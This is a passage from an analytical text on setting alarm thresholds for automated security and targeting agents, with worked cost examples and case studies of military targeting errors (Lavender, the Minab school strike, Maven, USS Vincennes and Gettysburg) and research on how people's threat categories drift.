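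### Pricing the two errors

Whether a precision of 2% is good enough depends on what the agent does when an alarm goes off. Let p be the probability that an event is an attack. Let C_F be the added cost of acting on a harmless event, compared with leaving it alone, and C_M the added cost of ignoring a real attack, compared with acting on it. The expected cost of acting wrongly is (1 − p)C_F, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is pC_M. Acting is the better choice when

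(1 − p)C_F < pC_M, or p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a needless block and a missed break-in are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which aim for the highest accuracy, implicitly use this threshold. An agent trained only for accuracy therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, even if nobody decided that they were.

The threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 2% on each legitimate card payment it approves and loses the whole amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. It may therefore be right to refuse a large payment that is probably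 legitimate.

Nesse's smoke-detector principle applies the same rule to defences that take little effort and protect against serious harm. Running from a noise that might be a lion uses 100 calories, and being caught by the lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The runner uses the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so ignoring a real one means a net loss of 9,900, which is 99 times the loss from a false alarm. Running is therefore worthwhile when the probability of a lion is above 100/(100 + 9,900), or 1%. Johnson et al. (2013) explain that makers of smoke alarms similarly accept alarms over burnt toast, deliberately, to avoid missing a fire.

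Nesse's figure of 99 false alarms in 100 applies only to noises exactly at that threshold. The share should be lower across all flights, because some noises are much more lion-like than others. An agent's owners can use this as a simple check, because if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, the precision of its alarms should not be lower than its threshold, except by chance.

Nesse's calculation also assumes that running always works. If it saved only half the people who met a lion, the threshold would double to 2%, since a less effective response is worth making less often.

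By this reasoning, the shop's agent could be right to act on alarms that are false 98% of the time. Suppose that acting on a harmless event causes 1 unit of loss and ignoring an attack causes 99. Acting on a day's alarms would then cause about 1,000 units of loss and prevent about 1,960.

### When a false alarm provokes retaliation

The threshold should be higher if a false alarm could provoke retaliation. Suppose the agent responds to suspicious traffic by disabling the computer that sent it, which belongs to another company. An innocent owner would see an unprovoked attack. If there is a 50% chance that the owner retaliates, and retaliation would add 98 units to the shop's loss, the expected loss from a false alarm rises from 1 unit to 50. The threshold then rises from 1% to 50/149, or about 34%.

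Acting on all of a day's alarms would now cost about 50,000 units and still save only 1,960. Acting on an alarm alone would be justified only if the detector raised no more than about 39 false alarms a day, a rate of roughly 1 in 25,000.

Retaliation may also affect the cost of acting against real attackers, and ignoring an attack may have later costs of its own. The threshold moves with each assumption:

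| Assumption | C_F | C_M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate costs only | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Innocent owners may retaliate | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Real attackers may retaliate too, at the same expected cost | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Only innocent owners may retaliate, but an ignored attack invites a second | 50 | 198 | 20% |

The argument from deterrence, in the last row, has some force because an agent that lets every intruder go may attract more. But even doubling the loss from a miss lowers the threshold only to 20%, far above the 1% suggested by the immediate losses.

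These figures are invented, and a designer will rarely know the chance of retaliation. But leaving it out is no more cautious than guessing, because that sets it at zero. A designer can instead work out how large the chance would have to be to change the decision. With 20 true and 1,000 false alarms a day, acting stops being worthwhile once responding to a false alarm does about 2 units of harm on average. If retaliation does 98 units of harm and acting already does 1, about a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to reach that point.

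Designers can easily leave out the cost of retaliation because it comes later and may fall on another department, while the immediate cost of a false alarm appears in the security team's own workload. Tests usually score each case separately, so they do not count anything that happens afterwards. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, states that a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". That is a fair assumption for an agent that only sorts alerts for people to read. But a threshold based on such a test would be far too low for an agent that can disable other companies' computers.

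The theory does not require this omission. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023) models when animals flee and call out, and it follows the standard practice of counting each outcome's lifetime effect on the animal's fitness. A defensive agent would do the equivalent by counting everything that follows from its response, including what the other side does next.

A low threshold is still right for responses that use few resources, are easy to undo and give an innocent party little to resent. The shop's agent could save extra logs, ask a user for a second password or delay an unusual file transfer for five minutes, even when the probability of an attack is 1% or less. Responses that need a person call for a higher threshold, even if each takes little time. At ten minutes per alarm, 1,000 false alarms a day would take 167 hours of work, and tired analysts would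 miss some of the real attacks.

Lemon found that the share of organisations with fully automated responses fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, and suggested that caution about false positives and business disruption was a likely reason. Partly automated responses were more common, at 66%.

### What a threshold cannot fix

Raising the threshold removes the cases that look least like attacks, but not the harmless ones that look exactly like attacks. The supercomputing centre paid outside firms to test its defences. Their scans were harmless but resembled the start of an attack, and they set off 2.7 million alerts, almost a fifth of the total that Yang and colleagues sorted. The most persistent "attacker" that the centre's automatic system blocked, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the system and had not documented.

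Suppose 600 of the shop's 1,000 daily false alarms come from hired testers whose scans score as high as real attacks. The other 400 come from ordinary events with lower scores, and a higher threshold can remove 380 of them without missing any attacks.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Raise the threshold | 20 | 620 | 3% |
| Exclude the testers | 20 | 400 | 5% |
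| Do both | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Raising the threshold further would start to remove attackers as well as testers from those flagged. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds a similar limit in a model of systems that flag people for matching a suspect's attributes. Requiring more matches quickly reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but the system also starts to miss real targets once it requires more matches than a target typically has.

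An overbroad category also makes the cost rule set the wrong threshold, because C_M is the cost of ignoring a real attack and most cases in the category are not attacks. Suppose the fuel depot's owners define every unregistered drone near the fence as hostile, though only 1 in 100 of them is attacking. They enter 99 as the cost of ignoring a "hostile" drone and 1 as the cost of a false alarm. Under the rule, the agent fires when it is just 1% sure that a drone is unregistered. But even when it is certain of that, the chance of an attack is only 1%, so firing merely breaks even. If a false alarm costs 50 instead, firing loses about 48.5 units on average. Requiring 99.9% certainty that a drone is unregistered would not prevent this mistake.

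The remedy is to change what the agent looks for. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied the rules that security teams use to detect attacks on networks. Rules that relied on indirect signs of an attack, or failed to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones, created significantly more work for analysts. So did rules that matched very general characteristics in the hope of catching more attacks. A security team that applied better design principles reduced its workload while keeping its coverage.

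But teams often add an exception instead of rewriting a rule, because rewriting takes time and the logs sometimes contain nothing that separates harmless events from attacks. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in place three years later. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular method of attack.

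Among the exceptions based on a program's name or location, 64% would let through an attacker with no special privileges who chose the right filename. Others apply only to programs in a protected folder, which an attacker would need privileges to write to. The shop should therefore identify its testers by something that is hard to copy, and end the exclusion when their contract ends.

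## Labels and records in military target selection

A list of enemies must be checked and updated, because a careless or outdated entry can make a target of a harmless person or building. This can happen even when nobody has written a broad definition of a threat. A model can learn an overly broad definition from badly labelled examples, as Israeli officers alleged of a system called Lavender. A database can also keep a label that is no longer correct, as one did before a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran.

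### Labels in the Lavender system

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, investigated how the Israeli military chose people to bomb in Gaza early in the war that began in October 2023. Its main sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and the details below are their allegations.

The military gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned which characteristics these people shared, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched. Anyone with a high rating automatically became a potential target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had proposed such a machine. The book's examples of useful characteristics included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

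One source said that the team training Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples included civil defence workers, who do rescue and firefighting, and staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. The source warned that training on these people's communications made the system more likely to select other civilians by mistake.

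The fuel depot's owners could make the same error. Suppose they have 100 recordings labelled "hostile drone", of which 80 show armed drones and 20 show news crews' drones that ignored a warning to leave. They train their agent on half the recordings and test it on the rest. The agent will learn to flag news crews' drones, and an ordinary test like this one will not reveal the problem. About ten of the test recordings will show news crews' drones, and each one the agent flags will count as correct. The agent could get a perfect score even though about a fifth of the drones it flagged were harmless. Guard models, which screen text for attacks, can also learn the wrong features from their examples.

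According to the officers, the military checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand, found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and then approved wide use of the system. At its peak, Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of them had little or no connection to an armed group. The number who were not fighters may have been higher, because a ministry clerk or a police officer could also count as affiliated with Hamas.

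### Lowering the cut-off to find more targets

The length of the list depended on where the military set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. One officer told +972 Magazine that when the definition was broader, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Another said that on days with too few targets they attacked "at a lower threshold", and that superiors constantly pressed them for more targets.

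A shortage of targets is a poor reason to lower a cut-off score. The cut-off should depend on how much harm is done by selecting someone who is not a fighter and by missing someone who is, and a shortage changes neither. Suppose a cut-off of 90 selects 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters, and lowering it to 80 adds another 1,000, of whom 500 are fighters. The share of fighters on the whole list falls only from 90% to 70%, but half of the people added are not fighters, and whoever approves the change should see that figure.

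The officers also said that the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked. Such an allowance calls for a higher cut-off, because a wrong rating could then kill a man's family and neighbours as well as him, and a correct one has less net benefit.

Human review did little to catch the system's mistakes. Officers did not have to examine why the system had chosen someone, and they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man. This check could reveal a mistake if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male rescue worker.

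The Israeli military denied to +972 Magazine that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

Human Rights Watch (2024) later included Lavender among the digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza. The organization drew on public statements by Israeli officials, media reports, interviews, and material the military had published, apparently in error. The evidence that the system exists therefore goes beyond the officers' accounts, but the claims about loose labels, the 10% error rate and the lowered cut-off still depend mainly on those accounts.

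### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a death toll of 168.

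The school building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. By 2026 satellite images showed a fence, a sports field and other signs of a school, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used the agency's outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

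A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had noticed the change and identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that word had not spread far enough among intelligence and military staff. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times found that the analyst had recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

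Two other safeguards failed. The Pentagon keeps a "no-strike list" of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the office that updated it, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's subsequent cuts to the office stopped the updates.

The second safeguard was a set of warnings about the age of the intelligence. Sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings were built into the software used to develop targets.

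Lavender's reported fault was in its examples, and the Patriot battery's was in its criteria. At Minab, the definition was sound, because a Revolutionary Guard naval base was a lawful target and a school was not. However, one entry on the list of places recorded as meeting that definition was wrong. Raising the threshold would not have helped, just as it would not help with an overbroad definition.

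US doctrine already addressed this risk by requiring current target data and a review of all available intelligence, according to Just Security, so officers may not simply accept a label from a database. The law of war also presumes that a school is civilian when there is doubt. In a well-known precedent, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

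The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own account. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation in April 2026, and Central Command then held on to it. Cohen's sources said that the military had not begun a standard intelligence review by early July, and that only a few officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Commanders who were still launching strikes therefore could not use those findings to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the standard review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

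In mid-October Bloomberg reported that the findings would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security had earlier considered a war-crimes prosecution unlikely if nobody involved knew that the building was a school.

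### AI's part in the strike

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. It can suggest targets and help staff plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computer-vision models to find people and vehicles in drone footage.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who described the base as a planned target, probably from a list the United States had built up over decades. On this account, people failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. AI mainly helped with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even an internet search could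 have revealed the school.

The other account gives AI a larger role. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors in Iran. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Albergotti says Claude was used to scan and summarise documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March.

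These accounts can be reconciled. People made the original error, and the label was wrong long before the war. If Maven then recommended the site, it passed that error on. Just Security warns that software can give an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". A fast system also draws on more old records in a day and leaves reviewers less time to check each one.

Albergotti is probably right that AI could have found the school, but the military already had AI in its targeting software and warnings about old intelligence. An automated check would have helped only if someone had been required to run it and act on the result. In September, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. How much this helps depends on whether commanders can still bypass the result.

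David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike. If so, that person may still have relied on the same wrong label. Witnesses at a congressional hearing warned in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

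### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single case, and a broader comparison might show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate. Shabibi (2026) attempted one in *Maven's dawn*, for Airwars and The Intercept. The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

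| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

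Neither part of the increase can be confidently attributed to Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The surge therefore began about eight months before Maven arrived. The military also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and relied more on contractors.

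Starting the comparison in April 2017 would at least put both periods under the looser rules, but it would still not show which strikes used AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses that. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement in March 2026 that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

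The number of civilian deaths in Somalia is disputed. By early 2020 the US command for Africa had acknowledged two, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon.

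The published accuracy figures for Maven are also inconclusive. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

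None of these figures separates false alarms from misses, and correctly identifying a truck does not show who is in it. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was treating it as hostile.

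### Rules for labels and records

An agent's owners can prevent some of these errors by deciding who may add or remove a label. Adding someone to a list of enemies should require two people to judge the evidence independently. If they often disagree about police officers, the definition of an enemy needs work before anyone trains a model on it. Labels should also record each person's role, such as "fighter", "police" or "rescue worker", because nobody can later separate these groups if the file lists them all only as "affiliated".

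One person should be able to suspend a target's entry alone. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab needed both a place to write a note and a way to suspend the building's entry in the database that commanders used. This could let a careless or disloyal employee protect a real target, but for a fixed building, a second analyst can usually review the suspension within a day, and little is lost by waiting.

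The owners should then decide which proxies to bar. A proxy is a feature that stands in for what matters, and it can lose most of its predictive value when circumstances change. Suppose that 2% of a town's adults are fighters, and that 60% of fighters but only 5% of non-fighters often change phones. Someone who often changes phones then has about a 20% chance of being a fighter. If bombing drives people from their homes and the share of non-fighters who often change phones rises to 30%, that chance falls to about 4%, but a model trained on the earlier data will keep giving the feature its old weight.

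Features that depend on whom a person knows or where they live need particular caution, because relatives, neighbours and rescue workers share them with fighters. An agent might use such a feature to decide where to look, but should never count it as evidence for an attack. Removing the feature from the data may not be enough, since a model can often infer it from other features. The owners also need to test the agent on data about people who have the feature and are known to be harmless.

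Records need an expiry date based on how fast the facts in them change. If 1% of the buildings on a military target list turn to civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 that nobody has checked for seven years will have about 68 wrong entries. Checking every entry twice a year would keep that number at or below about five, if the checks caught every change. The rate of change is uncertain and will vary from place to place, so the people who maintain the list should estimate it from a sample of old entries.

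An expired record should block a strike until someone has verified the target again. The warnings before Minab did not block strikes, because commanders could bypass them. Checks may take less time than the word "expediency" suggests. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 fixed targets would take 250 hours, or about 31 analysts working one eight-hour day. Finding qualified analysts may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that in 2017 he could already barely find people for targeting jobs.

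Expiry means that the evidence for an attack must be about how people use a building now, so it does not have to protect an enemy who moves weapons into a former school. Targets that are moving or already attacking need a different rule, because nobody can spend a day checking them.

Nobody should be able to lower a cut-off just because the target list is too short. The agent should never be able to change a cut-off itself, and the person who approves a change should not be judged by the number of targets. Before deciding, that person should see a hand-checked sample of the cases the lower cut-off would add, with fighters and civilians counted separately. The agent should log the cut-off, the label and the age of the record for every case it recommends, so that investigators can find out whether AI played a part in a mistaken strike.

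## Why people and weapon crews see more threats under pressure

People label the examples an agent learns from, approve its alarms and write much of the text that language models train on. If they start counting more things as threats, the agent may do the same, even if nobody has rewritten a definition or lowered a cut-off. People's judgements can shift slowly, when threats become rare and they never learn whether they were right, or within minutes, when a crew expects an attack and has little time to check.

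### Blue dots and threatening faces

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the rest.

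The students who saw a steady share of blue dots judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. Those who saw fewer blue dots over time began to call some dots in the middle of the colour range blue that they had earlier called not blue. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change. They reported curves and statistical coefficients but no single figure for how far the boundary moved, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its practical size.

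The same thing happened with threats. The researchers showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. As faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6% of the total, the students began to see threats in faces they would earlier have judged harmless. In another experiment, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics committee and judged 240 proposals. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

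The shift appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and it was about as large when the drop was sudden. In another experiment, the researchers asked some students to judge the same colour the same way throughout. They gave others the same instruction and offered them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift. With the bonus, the shift was about 30% smaller than with no instruction, judging by the coefficients.

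This shift probably happens because people compare each case with others they have seen recently. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a later study by Levari that extended the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position. The shift then shrank or disappeared. People who review an agent's alarms might therefore keep a steadier standard if they regularly see clear examples of real attacks, though this is a large extrapolation from experiments with coloured dots. Albrecht and Spektor also note that the effect is not universal. For example, it seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's.

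### Missing rare weapons

Research on visual search had found the opposite. In a simulation of airport X-ray screening, people searching luggage for guns and knives missed far more of them when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. This low-prevalence effect occurred mainly because people wanted stronger evidence before they reported a weapon.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that feedback can explain the difference. They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the results of 51 people, who each did it once being told after every dot whether they were right, and once without feedback. The share of blue dots fell abruptly from 50% to 10%. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed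 in either version, so the change was in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

The researchers suggest that without feedback, people notice only that they are saying "yes" less often than before, and may compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they suggest, people also notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious. This caution can last after the feedback stops. When the researchers repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had done the feedback version first did not widen their category in the version without feedback.

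A human reviewer at the fuel depot could gradually become more or less willing to classify a drone as attacking. Suppose she practises on recordings in which half the drones are attacking, and ends up flagging 90% of the attacking drones and 10% of the harmless ones. She then starts real work, where 60 drones in 1,000 are attacking.

| Reviewer's standard | Attacks caught (of 60) | False alarms (of 940) | Precision |
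|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54 | 94 | 36% |
| Wider, as without feedback (c = −0.5) | 58 | 204 | 22% |
| Narrower, as with feedback (c = +0.5) | 47 | 35 | 57% |

The size of each shift in the table is invented. The wider standard catches four more attacks but raises 110 more false alarms, while the narrower one misses seven more attacks. Some narrowing is sensible when attacks are rare, unless a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm.

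People at work often get feedback on only one kind of mistake. A security analyst who investigates an alarm learns if it was false, but may never hear about an attack that set off no alarm. Lyu and colleagues' explanation suggests that this analyst will become too reluctant to call something an attack. Someone who labels recordings for a training set and never learns what the drones were doing is more likely to widen the threat category.

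### USS Vincennes

Crews in combat may see too many threats because they expect an attack and interpret what they see to fit. The rarity of threats cannot explain this error. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, students called fewer shades blue, so frequent attacks should make a crew slower to call an ambiguous aircraft hostile.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, recorded the aircraft's path and what the operators' screens showed. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared these recordings with the crew's accounts.

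| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent towards the ship |
| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor | A turn out of the corridor to attack |

The F-14 label came from a single reading of a military code. An operator had pointed his identification equipment at the airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions had also extended its range, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the air-defence team remained convinced even though the code never reappeared.

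They had reasons to expect one. Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. The Vincennes was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats. In the month before, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But crews had challenged only the aircraft that worried them, so these figures didn't reflect how much civilian traffic there was. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's control centres in a single week that July.

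The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings either, which the crew took as a sign of hostility. But some of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and the investigators found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing.

The most puzzling error was that a petty officer kept reporting a descent when his display would have shown a climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that does not fit. The captain's main adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on the screen in front of him, but he passed the report on because, he explained, he "had no reason to doubt them".

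Three other crew members believed that the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if they did. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% beforehand, and a crew member is nine times as likely to report a descent when the aircraft is an attacker as when it is an airliner. One report raises the chance of an attack to about 8%. Three independent reports raise it to about 88%, but if two of the three people are only repeating the first, it stays at about 8%.

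An expectation of attack is legitimate evidence, and it has to carry more weight when there is little time to gather other evidence. On the Vincennes, it was probably counted twice, first because it made an attack seem likely from the start, and again because it shaped the altitude reports, which Captain Rogers took as new information. Rogers had resisted a recommendation to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an attacker. Waiting should have helped him, but the reports got worse. One general estimated that he had less than a minute for the final decision, about as long as the Patriot crew had in 2003.

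The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. The ship had first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe argued that Rogers would still have had to treat it as a possible attacker without the F-14 label. He judged that Rogers had no other prudent choice and that Iran bore the main responsibility.

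If Crowe was right, the threat category was more to blame than the misreading. The ship treated an unknown approaching aircraft as hostile until it proved otherwise, which an airliner could not do if its pilots did not know that the ship was addressing them. Some evidence suggests that another judgement was possible. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of a second US ship, the Sides, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The Sides was about 18 miles away and not in the gun battle.

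Crowe still recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report that arrives just before a captain fires and changes the crew's understanding of the situation. He also suggested that the ship's large screens, which could not show altitude in real time, indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### USS Gettysburg

More than 36 years later, another US Aegis cruiser fired on its own side. Early on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg launched two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet.

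The Navy published its inquiry a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile. Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had struck the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. The crew also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the jets appeared in the ship's system as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

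People on the Vincennes misreported an aircraft that the ship's equipment had tracked correctly. On the Gettysburg, the equipment that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks, including the IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The crew on duty did not know the IFF was not working. The inquiry blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working properly.

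That belief made the missing identification seem like much stronger evidence of a threat than it was. Suppose a hostile missile never shows up as friendly, and a friendly jet fails to show up as friendly 1% of the time when the equipment works but 50% of the time when it is faulty. A missing identification then multiplies the odds of a threat by 100 if the equipment works, but only by 2 if it is faulty.

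The cruiser had also had little practice with the carrier group, as they had spent only seven of the previous 45 days together. The Navy's summary, carried by Seawaves, lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, which broadly means that colleagues did not step in firmly enough to correct an error. Even after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

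The inquiry judged the captain more harshly than Crowe had judged Rogers. It found the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", partly because he could have known about the faulty equipment and allowed for it. Neither case shows how often crews make mistakes because of what they expect, since inquiries seldom study the times when crews' expectations were right. The Houthis were firing missiles at the carrier group that night, so a crew that expected none would have been in danger.

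### Whether AI classifiers drift in the same way

A fixed classifier that scores each case independently of earlier ones cannot drift as the students did. It will give the same drone the same score on the first day and the thousandth, but as attacks become rarer, a smaller share of its alarms will be correct.

Retraining could move the boundary between categories. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network with a short-term memory to sort numbers into two categories, and made one category rare halfway through. The network then identified only 61% of the cases in the rare category, though 99% of the cases it put there were correct. This resembles the low-prevalence effect and is the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Training that minimises errors tends to favour the common category. The network's training also included the right answers, much like the feedback that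 made people cautious. Albrecht and Spektor acknowledge that more complex models might behave differently.

The result could also change if the training labels were wrong. If reviewers have gradually widened their idea of an attack, retraining on their labels would teach the agent the wider category. An agent retrained on its own verdicts would have no outside correction. No one appears to have published a test of whether a threat classifier retrained in either way widens its category as attacks become rarer.

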